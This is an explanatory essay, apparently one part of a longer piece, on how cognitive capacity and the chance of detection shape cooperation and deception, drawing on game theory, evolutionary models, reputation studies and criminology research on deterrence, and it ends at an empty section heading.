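# Cognitive capacity, the risk of detection, and the choice between cooperation and deception

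## What is the question, and which ideas does it need?

Cognitive capacity is an agent's ability to model others, remember past dealings, reason and look ahead. Greater capacity can help an agent find and keep good partners, but it can also help the agent cheat them with less risk that they notice. Biologists, economists and psychologists have studied which use prevails among animals and people, and AI researchers now run similar tests on language models. The answer depends largely on the detection probability, p, which is the chance that someone who can respond to a single act of cheating notices it.

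A coffee merchant fills one-kilogram bags for a café owner who comes back every week. He could put 950 grams in a bag and charge her for the full kilogram. If she never weighs the bags, he can gain a little each week for as long as he likes, but if she weighs every one, he will probably end up worse off, because she will demand the missing coffee and may buy elsewhere.

Now suppose she weighs one bag in four. If the merchant cannot predict when she will weigh and shorts bags at random, she will catch a quarter of the light ones. But if he has noticed that she weighs only on quiet mornings, and he can recognize those mornings, he will short the bags on busy days. She weighs as often as before, yet p has fallen from 0.25 to nearly zero. The risk of detection therefore depends on how well he predicts her as well as on how careful she is.

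With the same insight, the merchant may also realise that the café owner will buy from him for ten years if she trusts him, that she talks to other café owners, and that being caught once would cost him more than he could ever save in coffee. A merchant with less foresight might think only of the 50 grams he would save.

Greater cognitive capacity could therefore make an agent more cooperative or more deceptive. A capable agent might cooperate more because it sees the value of a lasting relationship and can pick out the partners who deserve one. It might also cheat more because it knows when nobody is looking and which lies the victim will believe. Both could be true of the same merchant, who might be honest with one customer and cheat the next.

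The café owner can reason too, which complicates both expectations. In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2019) use game theory to model how deceivers and their victims evolve together. They note that being smart brings a fixed benefit to someone deciding alone, but against an opponent it may matter more to be the smarter of the two. They also treat deceiving and seeing through deception as one ability, which is a simplification but a reasonable first guess. So if merchants and customers improve together, it is far from obvious that cheating becomes easier.

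### The prisoner's dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate. The best-known two-player case is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and makes each the same offer. Each robber gets a better deal by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, devised a game with this structure in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the prison story to explain it to psychologists.

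In the simpler, giving form of the game, each player can pay a cost c to give the partner a larger benefit b. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, defines a cooperator as someone who pays this cost and a defector as someone who does not. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player's own payoffs are as follows.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 − 1 = 2 | −1 |
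| Player defects | 3 | 0 |

If the partner cooperates, a player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, because a defector keeps the 1 that a cooperator gives up, and the partner's move stays the same. Two players who reason this way both defect and get 0, when they could have gotten 2 each by cooperating.

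Ordinary trade has the same structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bill, who has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose, who has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each must choose whether to hand over a cap or keep it. Suppose a cap is worth 1 to its present owner and 3 to the other person. Whoever hands over a cap loses 1 and gives the other person 3, as in the table. Both would like to swap, but each would prefer to end up with both caps.

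The argument for defecting applies to a single anonymous round, in which nobody can respond to the move later or tell others about it. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds in a row, and the players did not defect every time. John Nash replied that this result was little evidence of what would be rational in one round.

Cognitive capacity makes almost no difference in that single round. A player needs to know only its own payoffs to see that defecting is better, so a superb judge of character should make the same move as a player who doesn't realise the partner has a mind. Predicting others' behaviour starts to matter once it can depend on one's own, as it does when players meet repeatedly or have reputations.

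### Equilibrium and stable populations

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is an equilibrium of the game above because a player who switches to cooperating drops from 0 to −1. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player can go from 2 to 3 by defecting. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome, and the only one in this game has the lowest total payoff.

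Biologists need a related idea that does not assume reasoning. They imagine a population of types, each with its own way of behaving, in which the types that earn more leave more offspring or attract more imitators. The mix of types is stable if a few newcomers of another type cannot displace it. In Heller and Mohlin's version, all the residents earn the same on average, and a small group of newcomers earns no more than they do.

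Nowak's formulas show why plain cooperators fail this test. Suppose 100 individuals meet at random, and half of them are cooperators. Each cooperator has 49 cooperators among its 99 possible partners, so it earns 3 × 49/99 − 1, or about 0.48 per meeting. Each defector has 50, so it earns 3 × 50/99, or about 1.52. The gap is c + b/(N − 1), where N is the size of the population, however many cooperators there are, as *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* shows for the donation game. Defectors therefore spread until no cooperators remain. Natural selection thus lowers the average payoff from 2, when everyone cooperates, to 0, when nobody does, and nothing in the bare game reverses this.

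### Conditional cooperation and theory of mind

Conditional cooperators can avoid this problem by cooperating only with those they believe to be cooperators. Two of them who recognise each other earn 2 each, and a defector they recognise earns 0. Defecting is no longer the better choice, provided their beliefs are right.

Deception can undermine that proviso. McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, observe that almost all models of conditional cooperation had assumed that individuals can judge one another's conduct accurately and that cheats do nothing to hide theirs. A cheat who can mislead others about its conduct is treated as a cooperator. The café owner who buys only from honest merchants is a conditional cooperator, and she is only as safe as her ability to tell who is honest.

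Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and intentions to others and to use these to predict their behaviour. A merchant is using theory of mind if he expects a customer to weigh her next bag of coffee because he thinks she has begun to suspect him. If he expects it only because he has noticed that she weighs her coffee on Mondays, he is relying on memory. The difference is clearest in new situations. Heller and Mohlin cite a model by the economists Robalino and Robson in which an agent that attributes stable preferences to others can apply its experience to an unfamiliar game, while one that learns only from rewards has to start again.

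The primatologist Richard Byrne argues that most social complexity among animals requires only that individuals recognise one another, remember past help and rank, and learn quickly. He treats representing another's mind as a further step (Byrne (2018), *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*). Skilful social behaviour therefore does not prove that an animal has theory of mind. By definition, theory of mind favours neither kindness nor fraud. A merchant can serve a café owner better if he knows what she wants, but he can also use his knowledge of what she believes to fool her.

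### Failing to cooperate, cheating openly and cheating under concealment

An agent can withhold cooperation in several ways, and researchers often measure only one of them.

Failing to cooperate is the broadest category, and it need not be cheating. The merchant may have run out of coffee, misread the order, or decided that he does not want the sale. In *Toward an evolutionary definition of cheating*, Ghoul, Griffin and West sort cheats partly by whether they could have cooperated and partly by whether they deceive.

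Cheating openly means taking the benefit and withholding one's share without hiding it. The merchant takes the money and hands over a bag that is plainly half empty. McNally and Jackson call such an individual an "honest defector". The term is odd but accurate, since the defector doesn't mislead anyone who looks.

The 950-gram bag with the one-kilogram label is an example of concealed cheating. *The evolution of deception* calls an agent deceptive if it appears cooperative to its target but is not. McNally and Jackson's deceivers might wait until nobody is watching or lie about their record, and this effort lowers their payoff. Concealment is therefore worthwhile only if some partners treat cheats differently from cooperators. Against a partner who cooperates with everyone, an open cheat gets 3 and a concealed cheat gets 3 minus the loss from hiding. Against a conditional cooperator who recognises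 open cheats, an open cheat gets nothing, while a concealed cheat still gets 3 minus that loss, as long as the deception works.

Confusing these categories can reverse the conclusion drawn from a finding. When both players in a laboratory game see every move, neither can conceal anything, so we can't learn anything about deception from a high rate of defection. Conversely, records of deception among animals can include tricks over mates or in fights, where the animals were not cooperating.

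Counts of *detected* cheating are the most misleading, because they can fall while cheating rises. Suppose a merchant sells 100 underweight bags in a year and customers notice a quarter of them, which leads to 25 complaints. By the next year he has learned whom to cheat and when. He sells 200 underweight bags, but customers notice only one in twenty, so complaints fall to 10. Anyone who looked only at the complaints would wrongly conclude that experience had made him honest.

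### Being able to deceive and being disposed to

Tactical deception is misrepresenting one's past acts or present intentions so that another individual misjudges them, to the deceiver's advantage. McNally and Jackson point out that a deceiver need not hold any belief about the effect of its actions, so the deception need not be deliberate.

The behavioural scientist Robert Mitchell divided deception into four levels. *Catch me if you can*, a 2024 paper on free-living mice, describes them with examples. At the first level, beetle daisies grow spots that resemble female bee flies, and males looking for mates pollinate the flowers. At the second, a mouse instinctively freezes when it smells a predator. At the third, an animal has learned from experience that an act brings a benefit and performs it on purpose, but doesn't mean to mislead anyone. An animal intends to deceive only at the fourth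 level. Cognitive capacity clearly matters more at the higher levels than at the first, which requires none.

Even for an agent that could deceive on purpose, the ability to deceive is separate from the disposition to do it. In Heller and Mohlin's model, each individual has both a cognitive level, which affects its chance of deceiving a less sophisticated opponent, and a set of preferences, which determines what it would like to achieve. A skilled deceiver may prefer to deal honestly, and an agent that wants to cheat may lack the skill. Asking a subject to produce a convincing lie therefore tests ability. Testing disposition requires letting the subject choose whether to lie when lying would be advantageous.

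Measures of capacity, too, usually capture what an agent could do. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, simulated small neural networks that played social dilemmas against one another, and used the number of neurons in each network as the measure of its intelligence. They say this number measures the potential for complex behaviour but not how wise the behaviour is.

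Much of the dispute is about whether agents that are better able to deceive also tend to be more disposed to do it. Evolution gives some reason to expect this, since a skill that takes resources to maintain should disappear if it is never used. But the ability to deceive may be a by-product of modelling other minds, which has many honest uses, and in that case it could persist in agents that seldom deceive.

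### Where the idea came from

According to Byrne, until the 1980s most researchers thought intelligence had evolved to deal with physical problems such as finding food, remembering safe places and making tools. But in 1953, after watching male baboons manoeuvre around one another, Michael Chance and Allan Mead suggested that social challenges might select for intelligence. Alison Jolly made a similar suggestion in 1966 about lemurs, which were highly social and seemed to have little technical skill.

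The most influential statement came from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. Apes reason impressively in the laboratory, but he could find nothing in their natural lives that called for such reasoning. The wild gorillas he had watched for two months had abundant food, few predators and little to do. In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) argued that their intellect was for dealing with one another, and proposed that "the chief role of creative intellect is to hold society together".

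In the same essay, Humphrey wrote that members of a complex society gain from preserving the group and also from exploiting and out-manoeuvring others within it. Since an animal's rivals belong to its own breeding community, any heritable trait that helps it outwit them will spread, and the next generation of rivals will be harder to outwit. He called this a ratchet. He also thought the comparison with chess was misleading in one respect, because a good chess player is purely selfish, while social animals often make a partner's goals partly their own.

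Byrne and Andrew Whiten collected these early papers with newer studies in a 1988 book, *Machiavellian Intelligence*, whose title became the name of the hypothesis. They took the reference from the primatologist Frans de Waal, who had used Machiavelli's maxims to explain chimpanzee alliances. The name has misled people ever since. Byrne insists that the hypothesis covers friendship, reconciliation and mutual aid as much as trickery, and that it has no special connection with the personality trait called Machiavellianism. As Byrne reads him, Machiavelli himself advised a prince to be friendly, cooperative and generous until this no longer benefited him. How soon that happens depends a good deal on the victims. Whiten and Byrne (1988) remarked that a primate who deceives the same victim too often is likely to be found out, and may then lose the help of others as well.

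## When does the chance of being caught make cooperation pay?

A deceiver has reason to fear discovery only if it is likely enough and would cost enough. A short calculation gives the amounts.

Suppose the merchant and the café owner play the giving game every week, with b = 3 and c = 1. After each week, they deal again with probability δ, the continuation probability. This is less than 1 because she may close the café or move away. She cooperates until she catches him cheating, and then never buys from him again.

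An honest merchant earns b − c each week. The second week comes with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on, so his expected total is (b − c)(1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals (b − c)/(1 − δ). With b − c = 2 and δ = 0.9, that is 2/0.1, or 20.

A merchant who cheats every week earns b each week instead, but he reaches the next week only if the café owner is still in business and has not noticed. The chance of that is δ(1 − p), so his expected total is b/(1 − δ(1 − p)). That total is 30 if she never checks and about 9.2 if she notices a quarter of the light bags.

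Cooperation therefore pays when

(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b/(1 − δ(1 − p)).

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves δp(b − c) ≥ c(1 − δ), or

p ≥ c(1 − δ) / (δ(b − c)).

At δ = 0.9 the threshold is 0.1/1.8, or about 5.6%. At δ = 0.5 it is 50%.

The threshold is the same if he cheats just once. He gains c now, and with probability p he loses the rest of the relationship, which is worth δ(b − c)/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9 that future is worth 18 and the gain is worth 1, so a one-in-eighteen chance of being caught cancels the gain. At δ = 0.5 the future is worth only 2, so she has to catch him half the time to cancel the gain.

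If δ is below c/b, which is one third here, vigilance will not keep him honest even at p = 1. Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021), in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*, derive the same limit for direct reciprocity, in which people respond to how a partner has treated them.

### Hiding costs and false alarms

Concealment usually takes effort. If it costs the merchant d a week, he saves only c − d by cheating, and the condition becomes

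p ≥ (c − d)(1 − δ) / (δ(b − c)).

Suppose he can lower p to 4% by hiding his cheating, with δ still at 0.9. If hiding reduces his payoff by 0.2 a week, the threshold is 4.4%, which is above p, so he should cheat. If it reduces his payoff by 0.5, the threshold falls to 2.8% and he should stay honest. Once hiding reduces his payoff as much as filling the bag would, he has no reason to cheat even if nobody ever looks.

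The café owner can also make the opposite mistake. Her scale may read low now and then, so that she drops an honest merchant with probability f each week. Honesty is then worth only (b − c)/(1 − δ(1 − f)), and cooperation pays when

(b − c)(1 − δ(1 − p)) ≥ b(1 − δ(1 − f)).

At δ = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.435. If p is 0.2, the left-hand side is 0.56, so cooperation pays. If p is 0.1, the left-hand side is only 0.38, which is too low, although a p of 0.1 would have been more than enough with an accurate scale. Solving for p shows that false alarms add f × b/(b − c) to the old threshold. With these payoffs, each percentage point of false alarms raises the required chance of detection by 1.5 percentage points.

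| Continuation probability (δ) | Expected further rounds | Lowest p, no false alarms | Lowest p, false alarms at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19 | 2.6% | 10.1% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 16.7% | 24.2% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 57.5% |
| 0.33 | 0.5 | 100% | impossible |

Being more suspicious therefore does not always help keep a partner honest. If a customer drops merchants on the slightest evidence, she raises both p and f, and a merchant who expects to lose her custom whatever he does has little reason to be honest.

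Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove a much more general result of this kind. A player's potential gain from deviating from an equilibrium is at most the square root of the product of three quantities: δ/(1 − δ), which is the expected number of further rounds; the variance of the player's payoff; and the "detectability" of the deviation, which measures how much it changes the odds of the signals that others receive. For a single alarm that goes off with probability f after an honest act and p after a dishonest one, detectability equals (p − f)²/(f(1 − f)). With f at 5%, raising p from 10% to 20% multiplies detectability by nine, because the alarm becomes much better evidence of dishonesty. The limit holds even if a neutral mediator collects everybody's signals and advises each player what to do, so players cannot exceed it by sharing information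 better.

### Where cognitive capacity enters

The inequality has to hold each time the merchant is tempted to cheat. If he can predict when the café owner will check, he gains by cheating on the days she won't, however often she checks overall. Weighing one bag in ten at random would keep him honest, because p would then be 10% every week. Greater cognitive capacity can also lower d, since a quick thinker needs less effort to produce a plausible excuse.

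Foresight has the opposite effect. A merchant who cares less about later rounds behaves as if δ were lower, although strictly δ describes the relationship and not his attitude to it. If he gives each week half the weight of the week before, the effective δ drops from 0.9 to 0.45, and the threshold rises from 5.6% to 61%.

The short-sighted merchant cheats at first because she catches only a quarter of his light bags, well below his threshold of 61%. If he learns to take the future fully into account and to evade all but 10% of her checks, he will become honest, because 10% is above his new threshold of 5.6%. If he gains the same foresight but learns to evade all but 2% of her checks, he will go on cheating. The argument for expecting capable agents to cooperate therefore depends on their foresight improving faster than their evasion, which the algebra does not guarantee.

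The chance of being caught, p, also depends on the café owner's cognitive capacity. In *A Reputation Game Simulation*, Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm (2022) simulated agents that exchange true and false statements about one another's honesty. A liar estimates what its victim already believes and tells it a slightly altered version, since a claim close to the victim's own opinion is harder to recognise as a lie. Receivers also estimate others' beliefs and intentions, and use these estimates to spot lies. More accurate estimates therefore help both liars and receivers, so p could rise or fall when everyone becomes cleverer.

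### The folk theorem

When the inequality holds, the merchant has reason to be honest as long as the café owner does her part. They may still not cooperate, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium however high p and δ are. If she expects him to cheat every week, she should refuse to deal with him, and if he expects her to refuse, he gains nothing by being honest.

Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because it circulated among them before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, gave a standard version for patient players. Roughly, if the players are patient enough and no round is known to be the last, any combination of average payoffs that the game allows can result from some equilibrium of the repeated game, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff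 the others could force on that player.

In the giving game, a player can always secure 0 by defecting. Mutual cooperation, which gives each player 2, is therefore possible. So is an unfair arrangement in which the merchant fills every bag honestly and the café owner pays for every other one, which gives him an average of 0.5 and her an average of 2.5. He would still rather have 0.5 than nothing, and he can stop supplying her if she takes any more.

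The theorem thus permits cooperation, exploitation and permanent hostility, but doesn't predict which will occur. Rasmusen (1992) sums it up as the claim that an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes. Fudenberg and Maskin themselves later called the theory "somewhat disappointing" because it lacks sharp predictions. Dal Bó and Fréchette quote this remark in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*.

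Laboratory experiments imitate an endless game by ending each match at random, so that players never know which round is the last. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared such games with games of fixed length and found that the prospect of further rounds significantly reduced opportunism. Dal Bó and Fréchette then had people play many matches. As players gained experience, cooperation fell to low levels where it could not be an equilibrium, but it did not always rise where it could be (already reported in an early version of the paper, Dal Bó and Fréchette 2007). Pooled data from many such experiments, in Dal Bó and Fréchette's *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), again show that cooperation is more likely where it can be an equilibrium. For experienced players, then, meeting the threshold looks close to necessary for cooperation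 but is not sufficient.

### What people do with unreliable information

Players in most of those games could see exactly what their partners had done. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested what happens when players cannot. They had 206 people at New York University play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in random pairs, with δ = 0.9 and a benefit 3.8 times the cost. In the perfect monitoring group, each player saw the partner's actual move. In the public monitoring group, both players saw two signals, one for each player's move, and each signal was wrong one time in ten. In the private monitoring group, the signals were wrong just as often, but each player saw only the one about the partner's move.

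Cooperation should be hardest to sustain under private monitoring. If a player is certain that her partner cooperated, she should treat a bad signal as a mistake, because punishing it would only provoke retaliation. But if she always ignores bad signals, her partner can cheat freely. In theory, players can sustain cooperation only by randomising between trust and punishment with finely balanced probabilities, which seems difficult for volunteers in a laboratory.

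| Last four matches, except where noted | Perfect | Public, noisy | Private, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation over all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a bad signal (by monitoring group) | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Estimated share of lenient strategies (by monitoring group) | 33% | 48% | 51% |

People cooperated as often with noisy private signals as with perfect information, partly because they were slower to punish. A strategy is lenient if a single bad signal does not make defection certain, and leniency is valuable when false alarms are common. Suppose both players in the public game stop cooperating forever after the first bad signal about either of them. Even if both are honest, each round carries a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, and the pair would earn only 37% of what they would earn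 from full cooperation.

Leniency also requires more memory. Many players in the private game seem to have kept a running tally of good and bad signals, a strategy that hardly appeared under perfect monitoring. The average strategy had 2.2 internal states (distinct conditions it must keep track of) under perfect monitoring and 2.6 under private monitoring, and in this experiment the extra complexity was used to forgive mistakes. In the published version, Aoyagi and colleagues (2019) conclude that these changes in strategy reduce the damage that noise does.

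But cheating was easy to detect throughout this experiment. A defection produced a bad signal 90% of the time, while the inequality requires only about 18% with these payoffs and a 10% false-alarm rate. The experiment is good evidence that people can cope with false alarms, but we can learn little from it about how they behave when cheating is hard to detect. Outside the laboratory, people with money at stake do not seem content to rely on leniency. Members of the citric acid, lysine and vitamin cartels worked hard to share their sales figures with one another, according to work by Harrington and Skrzypacz that Aoyagi and colleagues cite.

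### Reputation among people who may never meet again

So far the merchant has had only one customer. If he can easily replace her with someone who knows nothing of his past, he loses very little by being caught, and a high p will not deter him. Experiments confirm the problem. When Duffy and Ochs had people change partners every round without seeing what happened in other pairs, cooperation broke down, even in groups small enough that it was possible in theory.

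Indirect reciprocity offers a way out. People respond to how someone has treated others, so a café owner can refuse a merchant who cheated her neighbour. Schmid and colleagues work out how much this helps in a group of n people who all observe one another, where an onlooker misreads a move with probability ε. Cooperation can be an equilibrium if the chance that the same two people meet again is at least

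c / (b + (n − 2)((1 − 2ε)b − c)).

With b = 3, c = 1, 50 people and ε = 5%, indirect reciprocity requires a chance of only 1.2%, compared with 33% for direct reciprocity. But once onlookers misread more than a third of moves, the required chance exceeds 33%, and people do better to trust only their own experience. In simulations, direct reciprocity also sustained more cooperation when people interacted for many rounds, even without errors, because it could more easily displace an established population of defectors.

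Indirect reciprocity needs a rule for turning conduct into reputation. In 1998 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed image scoring, under which a person's score rises after every act of cooperation and falls after every defection. People help those whose scores are high enough. But this rule gives nobody a reason to punish cheats. If a café owner stops buying from a supplier known to cheat, observers see only a refusal and lower her score. She would do better to keep buying from him, in which case he loses nothing by cheating.

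Under the standing rule, which Robert Sugden described in 1986, it is wrong to defect against someone in good standing but not against someone in bad standing. Panchanathan and Boyd showed in *A tale of two defectors* (2003) that standing can support indirect reciprocity even when people sometimes make errors, whereas image scoring cannot. To apply the standing rule, observers have to know the victim's reputation as well as the act. Some rules also take account of the actor's own previous reputation.

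In 2004 Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically through rules of this sort, restricting reputations to "good" and "bad". They found eight combinations of judging and acting rules that kept cooperation stable, now called the leading eight. All eight treat helping a good person as good and refusing a good person as bad. They differ over how to judge conduct towards bad people, but none judges by the act alone. Schmid and colleagues do find a workable rule that considers only acts, but it relies on forgiveness rather than accurate judgement, because it has to give some defectors a good reputation at random.

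### When people disagree about who is honest

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone always agrees on everyone's reputation. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) drops that assumption and lets each individual keep a private record.

Suppose a café owner misreads her scale, decides that an honest merchant is a cheat, and turns him away. Other café owners, who rightly think well of him, see this and conclude that she is dishonest. Some of them then refuse to deal with her, and anyone who still thinks well of her will think worse of them for it. A single error has set them against one another, even though they all apply the same reasonable rule.

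Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations of 50 in which individuals saw 90% of others' interactions and misread 5% of what they saw. When one individual cooperated with another, the recipient gained five times what the cooperator gave up. Each of the leading eight competed in turn against unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, and individuals tended to imitate those who earned more.

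Four of the eight strategies each made up less than 1% of the population over the long run. One of these was stern judging, which treats helping a bad person as bad and had done very well in earlier models with public reputations. With private records, its followers assigned reputations more or less at random. Another strategy survived about half the time but produced no cooperation, because its followers came to regard everyone as bad. The most successful strategy, consistent standing, made up 89% of the population, but even then cooperation rarely exceeded 65%.

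So an error rate of 5% can do far more harm than a false-alarm rate of 5% in the café owner's inequality, because each mistaken judgement leads to others. Greater cognitive capacity would not necessarily prevent this, because two excellent reasoners who have seen different things can still disagree about a third person. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025), even simulated agents that infer one another's motives coped better with their partners' mistaken actions than with their own errors of perception.

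Better information-sharing is the more obvious remedy. Hilbe and colleagues point to experiments in which gossip brought people's opinions into agreement, and suggest that norms which fail under private information may work when people discuss what they have seen. Finer reputation scales may also help. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) let people keep graded scores, so that one misread act need not change someone's reputation from good to bad. Missing information is a further problem, which Kim and Murase (2025) study in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*.

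### Certainty and severity of punishment

The merchant multiplies the chance of detection by the loss that would follow, so a one-in-eighteen chance of losing 18 deters him as much as a one-in-nine chance of losing 9. Criminologists call these two factors the certainty and severity of punishment, and the evidence on crime suggests that one is not a good substitute for the other.

The criminologist Daniel Nagin (2013), in *Deterrence*, found that studies of police presence consistently detect a deterrent effect, while studies that lengthen already long prison sentences find at most a modest one. He describes the sentencing studies in more detail in a later review. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of a comparable group with one such conviction, but the extra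 imprisonment probably cost far more than the prevented crimes. Tougher federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Offending in Florida also did not fall noticeably at 18, when people start being tried in adult courts and face much harsher penalties.

Evidence on policing suggests the opposite. In a randomised experiment, Sherman and Weisburd had police patrol some high-crime locations roughly twice as much as others, and calls to the police about crime fell by 6% to 13%. Of nine evaluations of similar schemes, seven found significant reductions, and none found that much crime had moved to the surrounding streets.

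The comparison between certainty and severity is not quite fair. Most of the sentencing studies examine the effect of adding years to already heavy penalties, and the last years of a long sentence may matter little to someone who discounts the future. A light but imminent threat can work well. In one randomised trial, the imminent prospect of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay overdue court fines. Nagin takes this as a reminder that certainty deters only when something unpleasant follows. He also limits his conclusion to the certainty of apprehension, since there is little evidence on the effect of the later chances of conviction or imprisonment.

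He offers an explanation that fits with indirect reciprocity. Someone who is arrested can lose the good opinion of family, friends and employers, whatever sentence the court hands down. Much of the punishment then comes from people who have only heard about the offence, and a longer sentence adds little to that part of the punishment.

Deterrence depends on how likely people think they are to be caught. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of Nagin's work, states that even very harsh punishment is ineffective if criminals think they will probably get away with it. A review from the consultancy NSI (2024) ranks likelihood first among the influences on rule-breaking, followed by the speed and then the severity of punishment, but adds that people's estimates of the risk do not always affect how often they break rules.

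Police officers also deter best where people can see them. In September 1944, the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the country's entire police force. Robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, but fraud changed much less, perhaps because fraudsters relied on their victims' ignorance and had little to fear from police on the street.

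## What happens to cooperation when agents can get better at deceiving?

So far the café owner's chance of catching a light bag has been fixed. But if hidden cheating is profitable, merchants who are good at it will prosper, others will copy them, and customers may learn to look harder. The chance of detection then changes with the behavior of merchants and customers, as well as influencing it. A model from biology and one from economics predict different outcomes for cooperation in that case, partly because they assume different losses for a deceiver whose deception fails.

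### Deceivers among conditional cooperators

McNally and Jackson imagine a very large population whose members meet at random and play the giving game repeatedly. Each member is a conditional cooperator, an open defector or a concealed defector for life. Disguise reduces the payoff of concealed defectors, or deceivers, by d per round.

Conditional cooperators mistakenly cooperate with open defectors in a proportion s of meetings, perhaps because they have no earlier conduct to go on. They make this mistake more often with deceivers, whose disguise works with probability q. If the disguise fails, they treat the deceiver as an open defector and still cooperate with probability s. A deceiver therefore receives cooperation in a proportion q + (1 − q)s = q + s − qs of its meetings with them.

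If x, y and z are the shares of conditional cooperators, deceivers and open defectors, the average payoffs per round are as follows.

| Strategy | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | (b − c)x − c(q + s − qs)y − csz |
| Deceiver | b(q + s − qs)x − d |
| Open defector | bsx |

In a population made up entirely of conditional cooperators, everyone earns b − c. A single deceiver who arrives there earns b(q + s − qs) − d, so deceivers spread if

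b(q + s − qs) − d > b − c.

The condition compares what a deceiver saves with what it loses. A deceiver saves c by not cooperating, but loses d to the disguise and b whenever a cooperator turns it away. McNally and Jackson use b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and s = 0.2, which gives the same three-to-one ratio of benefit to cost as in the café. At q = 0.8, cooperators turn deceivers away in 16% of meetings, so a deceiver loses 0.24 per round on average. It saves 0.5 − d, so it comes out ahead if d is below 0.26. At q = 0.5, cooperators turn deceivers away in 40% of meetings. The average loss is then 0.6, more than the 0.5 a deceiver could save, so deceivers cannot invade even if d = 0.

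In McNally and Jackson's model, cooperators need to refuse deceivers a third of the time to keep deception from being worthwhile when the disguise itself doesn't lower the deceiver's payoff. The café owner needed to catch only 5.6% of light bags at δ = 0.9, because she never went back to a merchant she had caught. Cooperators in the model have to be far better at detection because they can't hold a discovery against a deceiver in later rounds, so the deceiver loses only that round's benefit.

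Suppose that q = 0.8 and d = 0.1, and that a few deceivers appear among the cooperators. The deceivers earn 1.16 each while the cooperators earn 1, so they spread until no cooperators remain. Each deceiver then earns −0.1, because it still loses d on its disguise but has nobody left to fool. Open defectors earn 0, so they displace the deceivers. Cooperators can't return, since a lone cooperator among open defectors would cooperate by mistake in a fifth of its meetings and earn −0.1.

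Deception thus destroys cooperation and then disappears. Someone who studied only the final population would find no deception and might blame open cheating for the collapse.

### How deceivers and cooperators can coexist

A fixed q implies that victims never learn. McNally and Jackson think it more likely that cooperators get better at spotting deception as they meet more of it. In the simplest version, they set q equal to 1 minus the share of deceivers, so a disguise's chance of working falls from nearly 1 when deceivers are rare to nearly 0 when almost everyone deceives.

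The first deceiver then earns b − d against the cooperators' b − c, and it always gains, because McNally and Jackson assume that hiding costs less than cooperating. But each new deceiver makes deception harder for the rest. In a population consisting almost entirely of deceivers, a rare cooperator sees through nearly all of them and loses only cs per round. It does better than they do if cs is less than d. Neither type can eliminate the other in that case, and the population can settle at a mixture. With b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and s = 0.2, the formulas give these mixtures:

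| Cost of deceiving (d) | Conditional cooperators | Deceivers | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 60% | 40% | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 32% | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 81% | 19% | 0.73 |
| 0.4 | 91% | 9% | 0.87 |

Everyone would earn 1 if all cooperated, so the deceivers lower everyone's payoff, including their own. Cooperation still survives, and open defectors cannot invade because the cooperators still recognise them four times out of five. At d = 0.2, an open defector would earn about 0.2, while cooperators and deceivers each earn 0.56.

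The mixture can fail if deceivers become too common. With too few cooperators left to exploit, deceivers gain less than they lose by disguising themselves, and open defectors take over as before. McNally and Jackson give the condition for avoiding this as b(1 − s)x² > d, where x is the share of cooperators in the mixture. They also find that deceivers make up a larger share where cooperators give up more relative to the benefit they provide. They tested a related prediction against records of deception among primates.

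This happier outcome depends entirely on the assumption that victims get better at detecting deception as it spreads. The assumption is plausible, but McNally and Jackson chose the formula for its simplicity. Victims in the model become more vigilant without giving anything up, and deceivers can't respond by improving their disguise. They call for models of a cognitive arms race in which both sides can change.

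### When the skill to deceive has a price

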